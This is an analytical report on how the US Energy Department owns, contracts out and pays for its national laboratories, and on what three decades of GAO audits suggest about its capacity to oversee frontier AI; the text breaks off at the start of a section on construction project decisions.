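# Contractor-run national laboratories and the Energy Department's management record as evidence of AI governance capacity

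## How the Energy Department's laboratories are owned, run and paid

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories and pays universities, non-profit organisations and companies to run nearly all of them. Some lawmakers and analysts want DOE to test, host or oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Critics of this idea point to the department's contract management, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, has treated as a high-risk area since 1990.

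### The department and its laboratories

Besides setting energy policy, DOE maintains the country's nuclear weapons, cleans up after the factories that made them, and funds much of the basic research in physics. Three of its offices matter most here. The Office of Science sponsors ten basic-research laboratories. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE since 2000, oversees the weapons stockpile and the three weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Office of Environmental Management (EM) cleans up former weapons sites. The remaining four laboratories have narrower energy and clean-up missions.

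The laboratories' work varies widely. At the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025), Representative Randy Weber credited them with sequencing the first human genome, achieving fusion ignition and discovering 22 elements. He also counted 28 "user facilities", large instruments such as X-ray sources and supercomputers that outside researchers can apply to use.

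Federal employees run one of the 17, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which worked with industry on hydraulic fracturing. The other sixteen follow a pattern that officials call GOCO, for government-owned, contractor-operated: the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a private body employs the staff and runs the place. That private body can be almost any kind of organisation:

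- Stanford University has run SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, since 1962.
- Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit, has run Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State since the mid-1960s.
- A subsidiary of Honeywell, the industrial company, runs Sandia.
- Triad National Security, a partnership, runs Los Alamos. Defense Daily lists its members as Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, with the engineering firm Fluor and the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls as subcontractors.

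Operators do change, though not often. Defense Daily's *NNSA Awards Sandia M&O Contract to Honeywell Subsidiary* reported that Honeywell's company was taking over Sandia from Lockheed Martin, under a contract whose base term began in May 2017. At Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, Fermi Forward Discovery Group took over when the previous operator's contract ran out at the end of 2024. That change was smaller than it looks, because the University of Chicago and a consortium of research universities were partners in both companies. Most recently, the University of Chicago's *Department of Energy extends contract with UChicago Argonne, LLC* announced a new five-year contract for Argonne National Laboratory from 1 October 2026, continuing a relationship as old as the laboratory.

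### Why the government hired contractors

The practice of hiring contractors to run the laboratories comes from the atomic bomb project. The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025) explains that during the Second World War the federal government lacked the physicists to design a bomb and the engineers to manufacture one. The Army Corps of Engineers therefore managed the project, relied on universities for science and on industry for construction and production, and within about two years had some of the largest factories in the world running on remote sites. DOE has an interest in telling the story this way, but nobody seriously disputes the speed of the work.

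Congress then had to decide what to do with the plants in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a monopoly on producing fissionable material. The Senate committee behind the bill openly disliked the monopoly and wanted to reconcile it with free enterprise wherever possible. The bill therefore let the commission sign management contracts for government plants, to gain "the skill and experience of American industry". The reasons were partly practical, because the expertise was outside government, and partly political, because a state monopoly would look less like one if private firms ran it.

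Hiring is another reason for using contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2020) traces the model to a wartime belief, still common, that government is too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. Contractors' staff are not civil servants, so many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to them. This flexibility is the part of the model that applies most directly to AI, where the people a government would need are scarce and expensive.

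By 1951 the AEC had compared itself and its operating contractors, in writing, to an industrial company and its branch offices. It also set out four principles for the relationship, which DOE still reproduces. The commission bears legal responsibility for the programme. The contractor is an established organisation with proven abilities. The commission must have full access to information about the contractor's work and whatever power of control it finds necessary. The contractor must use its own initiative and ingenuity as far as the law allows.

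The last two principles are in tension. An agency that exercises all the control it might find necessary leaves its contractor little room for initiative, and a contractor with real freedom will do things its sponsor learns about late. The AEC never said how to balance the two, and much of the later argument over how closely to supervise the laboratories is about that omission. The Supreme Court noted the same ambiguity in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982). It called the agreements "a unique species of contract" and found it virtually impossible to describe them in the legal language of principal and agent, because the contractors follow the government's general direction but have substantial autonomy in operations and purchasing.

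Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, and its weapons and research work, along with the contracts, passed to a successor agency and then, in 1977, to DOE. DOE and its immediate predecessor also used the same type of contract for new purposes that had little to do with bombs: a solar energy institute, the navy's oil fields, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a planned nuclear waste repository, and the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled soon after construction began. DOE therefore has plenty of precedent for extending this type of contract to a new mission, though some of those projects failed.

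When the weapons factories closed and the job became decontamination, DOE decided that an open-ended operating contract was a poor fit for work that was supposed to finish, and it tried other kinds of contract. After a later review of all its operating contracts, DOE cut the number from about 52 to 29. By the end of fiscal year 2015 there were 22, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016). DOE still spent almost $19 billion on those 22 that year, nearly three-quarters of its total spending.

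### Two legal categories, recently renumbered

DOE's sixteen contractor-run laboratories all operate under management and operating (M&O) contracts and are all federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An M&O contract is the agreement under which a contractor runs a government site. FFRDC status belongs to a privately run research institution with a long-term relationship to a sponsoring agency. Either can exist without the other. The Strategic Petroleum Reserve has had an M&O contract without being a research center, and the Defense Department's Lincoln Laboratory is an FFRDC that works under an ordinary contract.

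The legal basis for M&O contracts and FFRDCs is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, which the government rewrote in 2025 under an executive order. The new text, called the *FAR Overhaul*, moves the M&O rules from subpart 17.6 to subpart 17.7 and the FFRDC rules from section 35.017 to subpart 35.4. The GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, says the FFRDC rules were retained in plainer language.

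The old numbers are still in use. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* explains that agencies first adopt the new text through formal exceptions to the old regulation, called class deviations. Permanent rulemaking comes later. CustomsMobile's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a copy of the codified regulation from February 2026, still had the rules at 35.017. DOE's own contracts guide, in a chapter dated the same month, still cites 17.6, which in the new text covers buying for the Defense Department.

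Besides changing the numbering, the rewrite removed the criteria for identifying an M&O contract, the trade site Executive Gov reported. Under the old criteria, the work had to need government facilities, require an especially close relationship between agency and contractor in matters such as safety and cost control, be separate from the contractor's other business, and be long-term and closely tied to the agency's mission. The remaining definition is looser. It covers contracts to operate, maintain or support a government-owned or government-controlled research, development, production or testing facility that primarily serves one or more of the agency's major programmes. An AI testing centre on a DOE site would easily fit that definition. DOE's own acquisition regulation still applies, so the practical effect may be small, but a secretary who wanted an M&O contract for a new purpose would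 now have fewer written criteria to meet.

Under the new Part 35, an agency may set up an FFRDC only for a special long-term research need that existing government or contractor resources cannot meet as well. Unlike ordinary contractors, the centre gets access to government data, other companies' sensitive and proprietary data, and federal employees, equipment and buildings. In exchange, it must act in the public interest, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor.

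A laboratory must also not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It may work for other agencies only when the private sector cannot supply the work and the sponsor agrees. These provisions would matter for a laboratory that examined a company's unreleased AI model, because they let it see trade secrets but forbid it to turn what it learns into a rival product. As the Congressional Research Service notes, the ban on competing covers the laboratory but not its parent organisation, so Honeywell can still bid against other firms for federal work while its subsidiary runs Sandia. DOE narrows this gap by generally requiring each operator to be a separate subsidiary that only runs the site.

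Before a sponsor sets up an FFRDC or changes the centre's basic mission, it must make sure that the government has enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work adequately and objectively. For frontier AI, this could be the hardest of the required steps, since one argument for using the laboratories is that the government lacks people with that expertise.

### How a contract runs

The cycle starts when Congress appropriates funds, usually with a separate budget line for each contract, and DOE decides broadly what the laboratory is for. Neither the funding nor the mission is very stable. E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* described an administration budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 that would cut major research programmes while the energy secretary promised more work on AI. Contractors also help shape the mission. DOE officials told GAO that contractors often develop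 the vision and strategy for a site.

Next, DOE turns the mission into tasks. The contract contains only a broad statement of work, and DOE assigns specific jobs under it through a work authorisation system. The officials told GAO that this let them add or change requirements quickly, sometimes within weeks. An ordinary federal purchase would need a new competition or a negotiated change to the contract. Any advantage DOE has in agility, meaning how quickly an institution can decide, hire, buy and change course, comes from this flexibility. Contract paperwork still accumulates. Changes to the current Sandia contract were numbered up to 286 by early 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Sandia National Laboratories* page.

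The contractor pays salaries and suppliers with government money from a special bank account. The Treasury covers each day's cheques overnight, so the contractor puts up almost no working capital of its own. Its accounting system must link to the department's, and its costs must meet cost principles that the department writes. GAO found that subcontracts made up about 30 to 50 percent of most management and operating (M&O) contractors' costs in fiscal year 2015.

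DOE's directives are internal orders on matters such as safety, security and project management, and a contractor must follow those included in its laboratory's contract. DOE published a revised set on 13 August 2026, after the department's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape* had announced an earlier order to ease permitting rules for the laboratories. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase revised or cancelled approximately 58 directives, 34 of them in that laboratory's own contract. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, reports that DOE's reasons were to remove outdated and duplicative requirements and let the sites work faster without compromising safety and security. It is too early to know whether the changes will compromise either. Most findings about how DOE supervises its laboratories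 concern the older, longer set of directives.

DOE checks performance partly through federal offices at each site and partly through the contractor. Each contractor must maintain an internal audit function, which DOE relies on for audits that government auditors would otherwise do. This function is part of a broader contractor assurance system, through which the contractor finds and reports its own failures. The system greatly reduces the number of federal staff DOE needs, but its reliability depends on the contractor's willingness to report those failures.

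At the end of each year DOE scores the contractor against written objectives, and the score determines how much fee it pays. In its guide, DOE prefers objective measures, such as whether a milestone was met, to judgements of quality because it considers the link between performance and reward clearer. This preference is hard to apply to research. Checking that a building opened on time is much easier than scoring the quality of the physics done inside it, so some subjective judgement is inevitable.

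DOE must periodically decide whether to extend the contract or reopen it to competition. The new FAR text requires a review of every M&O contract at least every five years, and for an FFRDC the head of the agency must also approve continuing the centre. Officials are supposed to replace an operator mainly when they expect a meaningful improvement in performance or cost. They must also consider the disruption and whether a qualified rival is likely to bid. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the department prefers full and open competition but decides case by case.

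In practice, the department often extends a laboratory's contract instead of seeking competing bids. An Office of Science table, now several years old, shows that neither Stanford's contract at SLAC nor Battelle's at Pacific Northwest had ever been put up for competition. According to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*, NNSA recently decided, without seeking other offers, to keep Honeywell's company at Sandia for up to another decade, to April 2037, at a value of about $63.55 billion. That is about $6.4 billion a year, compared with $2.6 billion a year in the award that first brought Honeywell in.

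The Energy Department does open some operating contracts to competition. NNSA is choosing a long-term operator for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, a weapons and clean-up complex that is not one of the 17 laboratories. *NNSA Extends Savannah River Site Contract with SRNS Through 2027* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NNSA asked for proposals in February 2026, received them in May, and in August extended the incumbent's contract to September 2027, for up to $2.3 billion, while it reviews them. Even a smooth competition can therefore take well over a year from the request for proposals to a new operator.

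### Staff, losses and reserved powers

The people who work at a contractor-run laboratory are employees of the contractor. DOE counts about 100,000 contractor employees across all its M&O sites, against about 14,000 federal employees in the whole department. When a contract changes hands, most of the workforce stays and gets a new employer. In 2017, for example, a scientist at Sandia could have gone from Lockheed to Honeywell without changing desks. Replacing an operator mostly means replacing its top management and its parent organisation. Because most workers stay, DOE monitors pensions and retirement medical plans, and reviews what the contractor pays its executives.

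Losses fall mainly on the taxpayer. DOE reimburses allowable costs whether or not a project succeeds, so if a building costs twice its estimate, the government normally pays the full amount. Under the Price-Anderson system, which Congress created in the 1950s, the government also indemnifies contractors against public liability for nuclear accidents. After auditors complained in the late 1980s that DOE did not hold its contractors to account, the department issued a rule in 1991 that made them liable for negligence. It later rewrote much of that rule and adopted a clause under which a contractor can lose some or all of its fee for specified failures. The operator's parent organisation also guarantees its performance, but the contractor's exposure is small relative to the sums it manages.

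The usual argument against making contractors bear more of the risk is that a firm would accept unlimited risk on a one-of-a-kind nuclear or scientific facility only at a very high price, if at all, and a university could not accept it on any terms. The government would be buying expensive insurance from organisations less able to absorb a loss than it is. I find this persuasive for construction and accidents, but less so for ordinary carelessness, which a contractor can do something to prevent.

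Only the head of an agency can authorise an M&O contract, and the secretary of energy cannot delegate that decision. The new Part 17 also bars contracts for directing federal employees, deciding basic government policy, handling the agency's own day-to-day management, or exercising police or regulatory powers in the government's name, apart from guarding the site. Laboratory staff could therefore test an AI model and report what they found, but a federal official would have to make any binding order. These limits are weaker than they appear, because under the same text the secretary's authorisation is sufficient proof that a contract respects them.

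DOE has ample formal authority over its operators. Under the new Part 17, every M&O contract must give the government broad and continuing rights to involve itself in technical and managerial decisions. Using those rights takes federal staff who understand the work well enough to know when to step in, but the M&O model saves mainly by needing few such staff.

### What the fee buys

The fee is the contractor's payment on top of its costs. Under DOE's guide, officials first decide whether any fee is appropriate for a laboratory. If so, they estimate a fee base, roughly the cost of the work, and look up the maximum fee for that base in a schedule. They then adjust for factors such as the difficulty of the work and the operator's tax status. The result may not exceed 75 percent of what the same calculation gives for a site that is not a laboratory, unless a senior procurement official approves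 more.

A laboratory contract can also include an "award term" incentive, which gives a contractor extra years for very good performance, up to a total of 20. In return, the contractor accepts a smaller fee, usually by 5 to 15 percent. In one sample clause, two consecutive "Outstanding" ratings add two years, and each further "Outstanding" adds another. An "Excellent" rating leaves the term unchanged, and a "Good" rating removes a year.

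Near the end of Lockheed Martin's time running Sandia, GovConWire relayed a press report that the contract was worth around $25 million a year to the company. That is just under 1 percent of the $2.6 billion annual value of the next contract, which went to a different operator. The ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two figures come from different years and the $25 million is second-hand. The $25 million figure also does not separate the fee on offer from the fee Lockheed earned.

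Round numbers show how a score becomes money. Take an imaginary laboratory with a budget of $2.6 billion, and suppose that a non-laboratory site doing comparable work could earn $40 million:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee for a comparable non-laboratory site (assumed) | $40.0 million |
| Laboratory cap, 75 percent | $30.0 million |
| Less 15 percent, in exchange for 15 possible extra years | $25.5 million available |
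| DOE awards 90 percent for the year's performance (assumed) | $22.95 million earned |
| Fee earned as a share of the budget | about 0.9 percent |

The contractor in this example has lost $2.55 million of its fee for a mediocre year. That is about a thousandth of the laboratory's budget but a tenth of the contractor's profit on the contract, because DOE's other payments only reimburse costs. Managers will notice a loss of that size, particularly if the money depends on something they control and can finish within the year. The fee can therefore plausibly get a milestone met, a safety backlog cleared or a late report delivered.

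The fee can do little about large losses. If a failure at the imaginary laboratory cost the government $500 million, forfeiting the full year's fee would recover about 5 percent of it. The fee also gives the operating company little reason to save money, since savings go back to the government and the maximum fee depends on the size of the work. Slow problems are even harder to address, because maintenance or security habits can decline for years before the annual score reflects it, and by then a different manager may be in charge. And because the fee goes to the operating company, a researcher deciding whether to report a colleague's shortcut has no direct stake in it.

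Keeping the contract is worth far more to a contractor than a good score in any one year. In the example, losing one year of the contract's term would cost the contractor another $25.5 million in future fees, ten times the deduction for the mediocre year. If Honeywell's fee at Sandia is also about 1 percent, the ten-year extension is worth roughly $600 million to the company. For a university, the prestige of running a national laboratory and the access its professors get may well matter more than either sum.

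That makes the decision to extend a contract DOE's strongest lever, and DOE does sometimes use it. The Office of Science's table implies that Fermilab's former operator had forfeited two of its 15 possible extra years. But the lever weakens when officials commit early. At Los Alamos, NNSA took up all five of Triad's one-year options at once, giving up four later chances to reconsider. GovConWire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period* dates the five years from November 2023 to October 2028. The lever also depends on DOE having another operator to hire, because an operator that knows it has no rival has less reason to fear a bad year. GAO found that about half of DOE's M&O spending in fiscal year 2015 went through contracts awarded without competition or after a single offer.

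## What federal auditors have found since 1990

DOE can discipline a contractor for poor work only if it notices the poor work, and GAO has been checking whether DOE notices for more than three decades. GAO's best-known conclusion is its 1990 high-risk listing, but it has since narrowed that listing twice. Most of the 17 laboratories have been outside it since 2009.

### How an area gets onto the list and off it

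The High-Risk List is GAO's register of federal activities that are vulnerable to fraud, waste, abuse or mismanagement, or that need transformation. GAO updates it about every two years, at the start of each new Congress. The latest update, *High-Risk Series*, came out in February 2025 and covered 38 areas, including Medicare payments, federal prisons and NASA's purchasing.

In deciding whether to list an area, GAO considers what a failure could harm, such as public health, national security or the delivery of a service. It also considers how much money is at risk, for instance through wasted assets or improper payments, and the amount must be at least $1 billion. GAO then looks at whether the agency already has an effective remedy under way.

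The dollar threshold makes large agencies more likely to be listed. According to GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024), DOE committed $46.3 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2023, so a little over 2 percent of that sum would reach the threshold. A small agency could manage its contracts far worse and still not qualify.

Before GAO removes an area, the agency must satisfy five criteria, which GAO's *High Risk List* web page defines roughly as follows:

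- **Leadership commitment:** top officials strongly support fixing the problem.
- **Capacity:** the agency has the people and resources to fix it.
- **Action plan:** a plan identifies the root cause, the solutions and the steps to carry them out.
- **Monitoring:** a programme independently checks that the fixes work and will last.
- **Demonstrated progress:** the agency can show that it is carrying out the fixes and resolving the problem.

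GAO rates each criterion "met" if no significant action remains, "partially met" if the agency has taken some but not all of the necessary actions, and "not met" if it has taken few or none. Where an area has several parts, GAO rates each part and combines the results into a summary rating.

Four of the five criteria concern the effort to fix a problem, and the last concerns results. An agency could therefore have committed leaders, enough staff, a sound plan and good monitoring while its projects still ran late. "Partially met" is also a broad rating, since an agency that has barely started and one that has nearly finished can both receive it.

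### DOE's place on the list

GAO put DOE on the original list of 14 areas because of the department's history of inadequate management and oversight of its contractors. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016), the audit of operating contracts, records two later changes. In January 2009, GAO limited the listing to NNSA and EM because the Office of Science had made progress. In 2013, it narrowed the listing further to contracts and projects worth at least $750 million because DOE had become better at managing smaller ones.

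The listing therefore still covers the three weapons laboratories, but it has not covered the ten Office of Science laboratories for 17 years. Its value as evidence about a frontier AI programme depends on which kind of laboratory would run the programme.

In its 2025 ratings, GAO placed the remaining part of the DOE entry somewhere in the middle. The table compares it with other areas that involve large purchases or long-term costs.

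| Area and year listed | Met | Partially met | Not met | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA acquisition management (1990) | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Defense Department contract management (1992) | 3 | 2 | 0 | Improved |
| Acquisition and programme management at NNSA and EM (1990) | 1 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Veterans Affairs acquisition management (2019) | 1 | 4 | 0 | None |
| Defense Department weapon systems acquisition (1990) | 0 | 4 | 1 | Declined |
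| The government's environmental liability (2017) | 0 | 3 | 2 | Improved |

Of the 36 areas GAO rated, 11 met more criteria than DOE's, nine had the same score and 15 did worse. The last row of the table also largely concerns DOE. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the energy secretary, attributes $538.6 billion of the government's $667.3 billion environmental liability to the department.

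NNSA and EM share a single score, but they differ. In February 2025, Exchange Monitor, a trade publication that covers the weapons complex, quoted GAO's view that EM was "close to removal from the list", with workforce capacity as its one remaining weakness. Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told a House committee the same week that EM's projects still often came in late and over budget. Both can be true because an office can meet most of the criteria before its results improve.

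EM's staffing has since worsened. A May 2026 GAO review found that the office's staff fell by 33 percent from fiscal year 2023 through 2025 and that vacancy rates reached 45 percent, according to Executive Gov. GAO's 2025 ratings cover only what agencies had done by the end of the previous Congress in January 2025, and the next ratings are due in 2027. On capacity, at least, EM is probably further from removal now than when GAO said it was close.

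### Planning and awarding contracts

Before an M&O contract ends, federal rules and DOE policy call for officials to consider alternatives beyond extending it or holding a competition for a similar one. For the 2016 audit, GAO read the planning documents for all 22 M&O contracts and found that those for 16, which accounted for about 70 percent of M&O spending, did not discuss such alternatives.

One alternative is to buy some support services separately. Support services, such as security and the upkeep of buildings and grounds, made up about 25 to 50 percent of the contractors' costs, and other firms could plausibly provide some of them. DOE had already tried using several contracts at one site and merging contracts at others, but it had not fully analysed the results, so it had little evidence of its own about whether the usual arrangement was best. GAO assessed only what the planning documents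 discussed, not the quality of the planning, and officials may have had good reasons they didn't write down.

GAO's 2024 audit examined DOE contracts from planning to award. The auditors chose 20 contracts awarded in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, each potentially worth at least $100 million, and searched the files for evidence of ten planning practices. They concluded that DOE had implemented eight of the ten. All 20 files contained market research, a written plan and milestones. The weak points were independent cost estimates and the use of lessons from earlier purchases. Some offices used waivers to avoid the estimates or replaced them with a model based on budget forecasts.

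The auditors then reviewed 12 cancelled requests for bids, every contract that DOE had ended early for reasons unrelated to the contractor's performance, and every award in fiscal year 2022 that came later than planned. DOE's contract database did not include all the cancellations and terminations, so the department could not easily tell how often they happened. Officials said such cases were infrequent. Changes in what DOE wanted to buy contributed to most of them, and the department had not studied why its requirements kept changing.

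Some of the missing cases were very large. Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements* describes one involving two weapons sites, the Pantex Plant in Texas and the Y-12 complex in Tennessee. NNSA awarded a single contract for both in November 2021, terminated it after a bid protest (a formal challenge to an award), and decided to seek a separate contract for each site. DOE also cancelled or terminated its first awards for liquid waste work at Savannah River and tank cleanup at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State. Officials confirmed that none of these cases was in the tracking data.

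GAO had reported similar problems in 2006, after finding delays in most of the 31 awards it reviewed from fiscal years 2002 to 2005. It warned that DOE had no systematic way to identify and share lessons from its contract awards. It also recommended that DOE track how long awards took, but closed that recommendation after the department described some measures it planned to review. Eighteen years later, GAO again recommended that DOE record its delays and learn from them. DOE agreed with all 12 of the new recommendations.

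These findings complicate the case for DOE's agility, because the department can add tasks quickly only when an operator is already in place, and a search for a new one can end without a contract. If DOE were in a hurry to start work on AI, it would have a strong reason to use its existing contractors, whether or not they were the best choice. Frequent failed searches could also reduce the number of bidders. In a separate review, GAO warned that firms may not bid for M&O contracts if they expect unfair treatment.

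### Comparing what contractors spend

NNSA relies on M&O contractors at eight laboratories and production plants, and a single weapons programme can involve several of them. Each contractor tracks costs in its own way, which federal accounting standards allow if the contractor is consistent. NNSA and Congress have therefore had trouble working out what a whole programme costs, or whether one site does the same work more cheaply than another.

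Congress told NNSA to set up common financial reporting, as far as practicable, by December 2020. Under the resulting system, each contractor translates its accounts into NNSA's standard categories every month and submits them through a data tool called CostEX. Managers at each site decide which category a project belongs to, so even careful managers could classify similar work differently.

Since fiscal year 2019 GAO has made 28 recommendations about this system, of which 19 were still open in June 2023. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) reports that DOE and NNSA had fully implemented two of those 19, partially implemented nine and not yet addressed eight. One of the two completed recommendations led DOE to require all its M&O contractors, including those at Office of Science laboratories, to report costs through CostEX since October 2025.

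The auditors checked progress against their own recommendations and did not test the cost figures. The audit is still directly relevant to oversight, because one advantage of having many operators is that the sponsor can compare them, and for most of its history NNSA could not reliably compare even their costs. If DOE asked several laboratories to evaluate AI models, it would need common definitions of the work from the start. Adding them later has already taken NNSA more than five years.

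### Paying for cleanup by the task

EM's current approach to cleanup, the End State Contracting Model, dates from December 2019. Previously, EM generally had to describe the work for a contract's full length before choosing a contractor. It now holds a competition for a master contract covering up to 15 years of work, then negotiates individual jobs, called task orders, with the winner. Each cleanup order is supposed to specify an "end state", a defined outcome that moves the site towards completion.

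Assigning jobs under a master contract lets the Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management describe each job when it knows more about the site. But the contractor already holds the master contract when it negotiates each job's price and scope. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office reported concerns that this lack of competition could make prices unfair.

In *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), GAO counted 57 task orders worth nearly $20 billion up to March 2025. Of these, 29 had defined end states, and the rest covered support work or cleanup that did not yet have one. GAO also concluded that contractors had considerable influence over how the Office of Environmental Management defined the end states, which determine when the work counts as finished.

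The auditors then studied 19 orders at five sites in detail. Nine were complete, and the auditors chose the other ten partly for their value and how close they were to completion. Three of the nine had no defined end state. The other six did, but the results were inconsistent. In three cases EM cut the work or carried part of it over after the award, so the contractor did less work and reached a modified end state.

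Costs for the selected orders grew by more than $500 million after award. The growth was uneven:

- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one order grew by about $217 million, or 45 percent. This was around two-fifths of the total.
- An order at the Nevada National Security Site grew by about $76 million, or 150 percent.
- Two orders at Idaho National Laboratory grew by about $118 million between them, but by only 6 and 12 percent.

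GAO measured cost growth as any increase in an order's value, and it attributed the increases to changes in requirements. The total may therefore include work that EM chose to add as well as higher prices for the same work. Because the documentation was inconsistent, GAO could not always tell whether EM had saved money on the completed orders.

The audit also compared payment types. Under a fixed-price order the contractor pays any extra cost, while under a cost-reimbursement order the government does. Costs generally grew least on the orders that put more of the risk on the contractor, but EM more often used types that put the risk on itself. Payment type may not be the reason for the difference, because contractors are more willing to accept a fixed price for predictable work, which would probably have grown less in cost under any contract. Nineteen orders are too few to separate the two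 explanations, but the results do give EM a reason to try fixed prices more often. DOE accepted five of GAO's six recommendations in full and one in part.

AI evaluation would be hard to buy this way because the methods change from year to year. The sponsor would have to define at the outset what counts as an adequate test of a model, or let the contractor define it.

### Relying on contractors to report on themselves

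GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) examines how EM's field offices decide whether a contractor assurance system works. The auditors reviewed three cleanup contracts, at Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos, and said their findings might not apply elsewhere.

For 2021 and 2022, the latest years available, the Hanford and Idaho offices declared their contractors' systems effective, and the Los Alamos office reached no conclusion. None of the three had defined "effective" or set criteria for it, and neither had DOE. The Hanford contractor reviewed a sample of its issues in the most serious categories and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented nearly 40 percent of them. At Los Alamos, a breakdown in the contractor's training programme in 2023 led to a stop-work order that delayed waste disposal and cleanup by 90 days.

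The Hanford figure came from the contractor, so the contractor's system eventually found the failure. But the federal office declared the system effective without a standard by which such a finding could have shown it to be ineffective.

DOE's internal inspectors have evidence that the problem is wider. In 2024 the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments studied a sample of about 4,000 issues at nine sites and concluded that contractors had inadequately managed 25 percent of them. Four contractors had classified hundreds of breaches of nuclear safety requirements as optional improvements, so they fixed them late or not at all. This evidence deserves more weight than GAO's three cases because the sample was large and representative.

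In a March 2026 survey by a contractors' association, 62 percent of contractor respondents called their assurance systems effective, while 67 percent of DOE respondents called them only "somewhat effective". Only 37 contractor staff and 24 DOE staff answered, so the percentages are rough. Both groups wanted clearer criteria from DOE. DOE agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations, and Executive Gov reports completion dates through 2028.

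### Recommendations still open

GAO gives priority status to recommendations that could save large sums, prevent serious mismanagement or help resolve a high-risk area. DOE had 27 open priority recommendations in June 2024. By April 2025, DOE had implemented three, and GAO had added seven to the priority list and removed one, bringing the total to 30, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025). By July 2026, DOE had implemented five more, and GAO had added one and removed two, leaving 24.

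The fall from 30 to 24 is real progress, but the count depends heavily on how many recommendations GAO adds. DOE's total of 270 open recommendations in June 2026 has the same problem. That total also grows with the number of audits, and DOE is audited often.

The most useful figure is the share of older recommendations that an agency has implemented. GAO reported in January 2026 that DOE had implemented 73 percent of the recommendations GAO made to it five years earlier, compared with 77 percent across the government. DOE therefore acts on most recommendations, though slightly more slowly than average. But the rate counts every recommendation equally, and rewriting a handbook is much easier than fixing a cleanup programme.

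### How much weight the audits can bear

Auditors tend to look where someone expects trouble. A senator asked for the 2016 audit, and congressional committees called for the audits of awards, cost accounting, task orders and assurance systems. In the audit of contract awards, GAO deliberately selected ones that were cancelled, terminated or late. This is a sensible way to find out why awards run into trouble, but it cannot show how often they do. The 2016 review of all 22 M&O contracts and the internal inspectors' representative sample are better guides to how common a problem is.

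Many of the findings also concern compliance with good practice. The auditors of the 20 awards, for example, checked whether documents existed but did not assess their quality. A complete file doesn't guarantee a good deal, and an experienced official might get one without recording every step. The opposite error occurs when an agency satisfies its auditors without solving the problem, as when GAO closed the 2006 recommendation because DOE had plans.

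But good practice sometimes changes decisions. DOE was building a plant to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel, and GAO credits a sound revised cost estimate with contributing to the decision to cancel it for a cheaper option. At Hanford, GAO repeatedly urged EM to pause construction of a $12 billion waste treatment plant until it had resolved serious technical problems. In May 2024, EM announced that it did not plan to resume building, which GAO counts as a saving of $6 billion over five years. GAO has an interest in claiming large savings, but EM did change course. Because it did so only after repeated outside warnings, the case is more encouraging about Congress's oversight of DOE than about DOE's oversight of its contractors.

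Construction data reflect results more directly than paperwork does. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that overruns on NNSA's major projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion between the 2023 and 2026 assessments. GAO has also criticised NNSA for not monitoring how its reform plan affects the high-risk areas.

GAO assesses whether an area is risky and whether the agency has dealt with the risk, not whether another agency or a private company would have done the work better. The ratings therefore allow a loose comparison between agencies at best. NASA entered the list in the same year as DOE, also has a contractor-run laboratory, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and has met four of the five criteria. That suggests the contractor-run model does not itself prevent improvement. But NASA does not have to clean up after a nuclear weapons programme, and despite its better score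 it is still on the list.

By the 2025 update, DOE had been on GAO's high-risk list for 35 years, which is unusually long. GAO has removed 29 areas since 1990, after three to 29 years, and half of them left within six years. Only three took 20 years or more, and the slowest was the Defense Department's supply chain management. Five of the 38 current areas date from 1990: DOE's contracts, weapons buying, NASA's purchasing, Medicare and tax enforcement. These are all very large, permanent activities, whereas many of the areas that left quickly were temporary or narrow, such as the 2000 census and the year 2000 computer problem. Part of DOE's long stay therefore comes from the kind of work it does.

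Leaving the list does not guarantee that a problem is over. The Postal Service left in 2007 and returned in 2009. GAO removed air traffic control modernisation in 2009, after 14 years, but reported in 2025 that 51 of the 138 systems involved were unsustainable. The Office of Science, by comparison, has stayed off the list from 2009 through the 2025 update.

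## Cost and schedule data from large construction projects

Construction is a harder test of management than paperwork because an agency has to state what a building will cost before paying for it. DOE set the rules for these cost estimates in *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2010), better known as Order 413.3B. The order covered most projects above $50 million until DOE replaced it in August 2026, so nearly all the published figures come from projects that ran under it.

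### Five decisions from need to operation

The order divided a project's life with five "critical decisions". A senior official had to approve each one before the work could move on.

| Decision | What the official approves | Cost figure at that point |
|---|---|---|
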